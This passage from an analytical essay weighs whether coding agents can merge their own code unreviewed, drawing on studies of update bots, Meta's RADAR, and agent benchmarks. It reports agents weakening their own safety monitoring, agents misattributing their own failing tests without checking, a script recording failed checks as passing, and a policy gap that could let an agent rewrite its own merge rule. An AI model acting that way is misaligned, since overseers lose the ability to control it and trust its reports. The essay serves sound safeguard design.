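The claim about unread changes is well supported. In the figures up to 2022, automation made only about one in nine Dependabot merges, but people made many of the others on the same evidence, a passing test. The claims about harm and resemblance are harder to defend.

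### A record of the safest updates

"Tolerable" seems a fair description of the accidents. By the earlier estimate, a busy project with average tests lets through about two breakages a year, and a developer can usually fix one by restoring the old version. Attacks did more damage, though in the axios case auto-merge accounted for fewer than a tenth of the upgrades that GitGuardian could examine.

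But teams had chosen which updates to auto-merge. Renovate advises leaving auto-merge off when someone wants to read the code first, and the University of Cambridge's cautious preset auto-merges only the least controversial updates. Suppose a team receives 100 updates, of which 80 are routine and break something 1 percent of the time, while the other 20 do so 10 percent of the time. If the team auto-merges only the routine ones, it can expect about 0.8 breakages and may conclude that merging unread updates is safe, but merging all 100 unread would cause about 2.8.

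Company figures for agents' changes have the same problem. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that reviews changes written by people and programs and merges the low-risk ones without a human reviewer. It had merged more than 331,000 changes. The changes RADAR reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the production incident rate.

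One of RADAR's gates is a score that predicts which changes will cause incidents. In an example that Adams and colleagues give, the score flags the riskiest 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The unflagged 90 percent then account for the other 40 percent of incidents, which gives them a far lower incident rate than the flagged group:

```
(0.40 ÷ 0.90) ÷ (0.60 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 0.07
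```

So sorting alone could produce a fourteenfold gap even if every change were still reviewed, and a stricter cutoff would probably widen it. Meta's figures are good evidence that a large company can pick out safe changes, but not of what would happen if it stopped reviewing the rest. Vercel's comparison avoids most of this problem because both groups of changes were low-risk, but it is much smaller.

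There is also some evidence that agents' changes did more harm than people's. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed changes merged in the first half of 2025 and looked for later pull requests that fixed them. Within 30 days, 3.68 percent of agents' merges had needed such a fix, against 2.34 percent of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found slightly fewer bug-introducing changes among agents' work, so it isn't settled whether agents do worse than people, and today's agents are much stronger than those studied. Both studies count only faults that somebody noticed and fixed.

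The bots' record therefore supports the narrower claim that a team can merge changes unread with little harm if it can tell beforehand which ones are safe. Safe dependency updates were fairly easy to identify.

### What a merge rule can check

GitHub's sample workflow for Dependabot checks who opened the pull request and what type of update it is. A stricter rule could also confirm that only version numbers and checksums have changed. An agent's pull request can contain anything. A rule can count the files and lines it changes, but changing a single line can be enough to let a stranger log in.

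Meta makes this distinction in its rules. Some of its changes come from codemods, which are programs that make one kind of edit across a codebase, such as replacing an outdated function. If a codemod's edits are fully specified in advance, engineers vet the program once and its changes can merge without individual review. Edits written by a language model can vary, so RADAR examines each one. Update bots and the scripts behind most of Spotify's automatic merges are more like the fully specified codemods.

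The bot's three-line edit, though, brings in a whole package of code that the pull request doesn't show. An agent's change is all in the repository, where a reviewer or a security scanner can read every line. The code also doesn't come from an unknown publisher, so an attacker can't get in by stealing a maintainer's npm account. This gives the agent an advantage on malicious releases, where update bots did worst. The advantage shrinks if the agent adds a new package, or if an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

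### Who would notice a mistake?

Thousands of projects may install datefmt 1.4.3 within a day. If it has a fault, someone will probably report it, and scanners check the release for malware as soon as it appears. But when an agent rewrites the web shop's delivery page, no other project runs that code, so the shop's customers are the first to try it.

The shop's tests also provide better evidence about datefmt than about the agent's work. The developers wrote those tests before 1.4.3 existed, and the package's author has probably never seen them. The measurements of test quality showed that a pass is weak evidence, but it is independent. An agent's change has to pass the same tests, so that check carries over. But new behaviour needs new tests, and the agent usually writes those too.

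Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested agents that were the only judges of their own work. They took 280 sequences of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects and gave them to ten models. Each request started from the code the previous one left, and the researchers ran hidden tests after every step without telling the agent the results. On average, the models completed 95 percent of requests taken one at a time but only 51 percent of the sequences. The agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

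Nearly every model's most common mistake was breaking something it hadn't been asked to touch. Good older tests have the best chance of catching such damage, so this is somewhat encouraging for projects that have them.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, compared an agent's own tests with independent ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small web services and tests for them. A second copy of the model, in a fresh conversation, wrote tests from the specification before it saw the code. The researchers ran both sets of tests against 46 versions of the services, each with one planted fault. The agent's own tests caught 85 percent of the faults, and the second copy's tests caught 95 percent.

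The researchers found no faults in the agent's services, but its tests left gaps. In a payment service, for example, the agent correctly tied the key that prevents duplicate payments to a specific user, but never tested this. A later change could have broken that protection and still passed every test.

### Following instructions and undoing mistakes

Barring bugs, Renovate applies a merge rule to every case the rule covers. A coding agent has to interpret its instructions, and it sometimes reads them as permitting more than they do. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A merge rule for agents therefore has to be stored where the agent can't change it.

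An agent's account of its own work is also poor evidence. *FeatureArc* (2026), a test of agents on features that change over time, includes 367 cases where an agent finished with one of its own tests failing. In 321 of them, the agent blamed the failure on something unrelated or on an older problem. It checked this by running the test on the original code in only 23 of those 321 cases. Some of the unchecked explanations may have been right, but a merge rule shouldn't accept them.

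A single merge is about equally easy to undo whether an update bot or a coding agent made it. A developer can restore datefmt 1.4.2 by putting three lines back, and can revert an agent's commit with one command. The two differ once other work depends on the change. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, a request that built on an undetected mistake failed about twice as often, and the agents eventually repaired only 14 to 33 percent of the tests that had started failing. Dependency updates seldom build on one another this way, because the next release of datefmt replaces the last.

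Agent-written code doesn't seem to be harder to build on than human code, as long as it is correct. When earlier requests had passed the hidden tests, agents did almost as well building on an agent's code as on human code, with an average gap of one percentage point. Agents also fix some of their own code. Of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found for agents' merges, about 70 percent came from the agent that wrote the change.

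Update bots are therefore only a partial precedent for agents that merge their own code. The precedent holds for changes whose whole effect a simple rule can check, and for some of those, the case for automatic merging is stronger with an agent than with an update bot. The bots' record provides little evidence about ordinary features and bug fixes, so anyone who wants agents to merge those needs evidence from agents.

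### What advocates and sceptics disagree about

Monperrus's argument doesn't rely on the precedent of update bots. He argues that people can't review agents' code properly because it looks plausible, the tests pass, and real scrutiny takes too much effort, so reviewers approve it as a formality while the queue grows.

Developers' own reports partly support him. In a survey of about 200 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents' output, and 51 percent found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Vercel found that before its experiment, reviewers approved over half of all pull requests without a comment, and 18 percent in under five minutes. Five minutes may be enough to review a colour change, and a reviewer may read carefully without commenting. Still, these figures make it hard to treat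 a required approval as proof of careful review.

An agent would not necessarily review better. Monperrus proposes that a separate agent check each change. To guard against shared blind spots, he would have several agents, possibly built on different models, agree before a merge. But when Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to judge finished code, the models were right 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Lenient models accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong code, and strict ones rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code.

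That result comes from a harder task than everyday review, because all the wrong code had already passed an agent's own tests. Sion and April's planted faults were probably easier to find, which may explain why an independent agent did so much better there. But their experiment gives little support to mixing models, because a model from another company caught 85 percent of the faults, no more than the original agent's tests had. They tried only one pair of models, so the second model could have been weaker.

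The sceptics don't insist that people read every line either. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) questions what independent evidence remains when one model approves another's work, but also warns that reading everything would limit agents to the speed of their reviewers. Cuadron and Gupta want a check from outside the agent, and even a crude one helped. When a request failed, sending the agent a single message that verification had failed and allowing one attempt at repair raised the share of completed sequences from 51 to 59 percent.

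Both sides would keep human review for high-risk changes, and half of the developers in the survey already required extra review by a person for those. They disagree about everyday features and fixes, where a mistake would matter but wouldn't be a disaster. For those changes, the advocates need to show that something other than the agent catches its mistakes, and the sceptics need to show that a hurried human reviewer would have caught them.

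### What each safeguard would become

Allowed classes are the hardest safeguard to copy, because agents' changes have no version numbers. One substitute is to sort changes by the location of the files. *Autonomous PR Management* (Bob, 2026) is a post published under the name of Bob, an agent that merges some of its own pull requests. Bob may merge changes to tests, most documentation, internal scripts and records of its own work. A developer named Erik has to approve changes to security, test-server settings, public writing and the documents that instruct the agent. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a similar control, in which administrators choose the file paths where Copilot's approval can count. The feature is off by default.

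A program can check file paths reliably, but they reveal little about what a change does. Bob's policy treats test-only changes as safe because CI validates them, yet a pull request that deletes a failing test can pass CI too. Meta is more careful and requires review for agent tasks with words such as "test" in their names. Bob's policy may have another gap. The program that decides what the agent can merge is in the same folder as a script that it classed as internal tooling, a category the agent may merge. Unless the ban on changing bot settings covers this program, the agent could merge a change to its own merge rule.

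Another substitute is a risk label. An agent that labels its own change low-risk is much like a publisher choosing a version number, since each rates the risk of its own change. The agent at least sees the project's code, which the publisher doesn't. But a publisher who chooses badly soon hears from other users, while the agent gets no such feedback on its label. Vercel has a separate model assign the label, and the model must first quote lines from the change. If it finds no evidence of risk, it defaults to "low", which suits a change to a page's colours better than a change whose danger lies elsewhere in the system.

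Meta's runbooks for recurring agent tasks are the closest equivalent to an update class. A runbook is a fixed set of instructions for one kind of change, such as removing unused code. Changes made with a runbook can merge without human review only if the runbook has had no production incidents for 60 days, few reverts, few human rejections, and enough merges to judge by. Each change must still pass the risk-score check and an automated review.

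To be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of merges in a class fail, a team needs about 300 merges in that class without a failure. This follows from a standard statistical rule of thumb that after *n* merges without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. Bob opens 20 to 40 pull requests a month, so it would need roughly eight to fifteen months to reach 300, even if all its pull requests belonged to one class and were merged. A change of model or instructions would arguably restart the count.

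Required checks carry over more directly. A project can require the agent's change to pass the existing tests and a person to approve any edit to those tests. The merge rule also has to read the check results from the hosting platform, because at Manji's company a script that agents ran recorded failed checks as passing. For new behaviour, a second agent can write tests from the specification, but such tests will sometimes be wrong. In Sion and April's experiment, fewer than 1 percent of them were wrong, but because a single wrong test is enough to stop a merge, they would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs.

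Delaying the merge of an agent's change achieves little by itself, because nobody else is scanning the change or trying it out in the meantime. Meta holds approved changes for a set time so that a person can still reject them, but this helps only if someone looks at the changes during that time.

A staged release might supply the missing evidence. The team gives the new code to a small share of users, watches for errors, and extends it to everyone if nothing goes wrong. Meta already releases much of its code this way, and *Beyond Code Generation* recommends it for high-risk changes. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) shows that real use can reveal gaps that tests miss. Agents rebuilt make, a tool that developers use to build other programs. Their version passed all the tests they had written for it, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program.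 The researchers found the missing features by trying it on real software, and adding them took about another week.

Staging requires enough users to reveal a problem and a way to measure how the change affects them. It also happens after the merge, so other developers may already be building on the faulty code.

An agent's merges need more detailed logs than a bot's. If Renovate merges a bad update, the configuration and version number show why. An agent's reasons lie in its instructions and session record, and *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that once the session ends, there is no colleague left to ask. Bob's log lists the files changed, the test status and the automated review result, which show that the conditions for merging were met but not why the agent wrote the code as it did. Manji needed session transcripts to find out which approvals agents had submitted through his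 account, but Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days. A team that relies on such records needs to save them, along with the model's version and the name of whoever gave permission to merge.

An agent's own changes can also be kept easy to reverse if each one is small and separate and the agent doesn't build on it too soon. Cuadron and Gupta advise users to try out a feature before asking for another that depends on it. Meta limits how many changes each runbook can produce in a day and can pause a use of automation after an incident, which also limits how much there is to undo. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the follow-up fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, so a fault often shows up while the change is still easy to revert. Some changes, such as deleting a column of customer data, need human review however small they are, because reverting the code won't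 restore the data.

### Three changes to the web shop

Suppose an agent proposes three changes to the web shop. The first tidies the spacing and quotation marks in a source file. The second cuts how long the shop waits for the payment company to answer from ten seconds to two, so that customers see errors sooner. The third rewrites the check that decides whether a visitor is still logged in.

| | Formatting fix | Changed timeout | Rewritten login check |
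|---|---|---|---|
| Can a simple rule verify the edit? | Yes, by running the formatter | It can see the new number but can't tell whether it is safe | No |
| Would the existing tests catch a fault? | Rarely needed | Unlikely if they use a fake payment service | Only if someone tested that case |
| Would waiting a week help? | No | No | No |
| Would a staged release help? | Not needed | Yes, if the shop tracks duplicate payments | Probably not |
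| What does a revert leave behind? | Nothing | Customers charged twice | Any access a stranger has gained |

The formatting fix is the easiest to merge. CI can run the project's own formatter on the old file and compare the output with the agent's version. If the two match exactly, the agent made only the changes the formatter would have made, so its description of them doesn't matter. This check is stronger than any the shop can apply to datefmt 1.4.3. If the two versions differ at all, a person reviews the change.

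The timeout is a one-line edit, so a rule based on size would let it through. But if the payment company takes three seconds to answer, the shop gives up after two and tries again, and both payments go through. Sion and April use this example to illustrate what a release report should catch. The tests miss the double payment if their stand-in for the payment company always answers at once.

A staged release could catch this problem where a cooldown can't. Suppose the shop takes 5,000 orders a day and sends 1 percent of them through the new code, and 1 percent of payments take longer than two seconds. The day's 50 test orders have about a 39 percent chance of hitting the problem at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Over a week, with 350 test orders, the chance rises to 97 percent. The shop would probably have to refund three or four customers that week (350 × 0.01 = 3.5), compared with about 350 if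 everyone had received the change. But somebody has to know to watch for duplicate payments. A person who knows how payments work might spot the danger faster by reading the line, and Vercel's rules would require a human review because the change concerns payments.

The login check looks harmless too. Suppose the new code compares a session's expiry time in milliseconds with the current time in seconds. The expiry time is always the larger number, so sessions never expire. Customers can still log in, the shop still refuses wrong passwords, and nobody in a staged release would complain about staying logged in. If the fault is ever discovered, it will be because somebody used an old session on a shared or stolen computer.

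Vercel and Bob both send login changes to a person, and Monperrus keeps human approval for high-risk code, so even the advocates wouldn't let the agent merge this change. As stronger evidence, Sion and April would also ask for a written requirement that the shop reject expired sessions, and tests that fail whenever someone deliberately breaks one of the access checks. Human approval alone might not be enough. The one rollback in Vercel's experiment that followed an incident involved a change to how the site redirects visitors, which the model had marked high-risk and a person had reviewed and approved.
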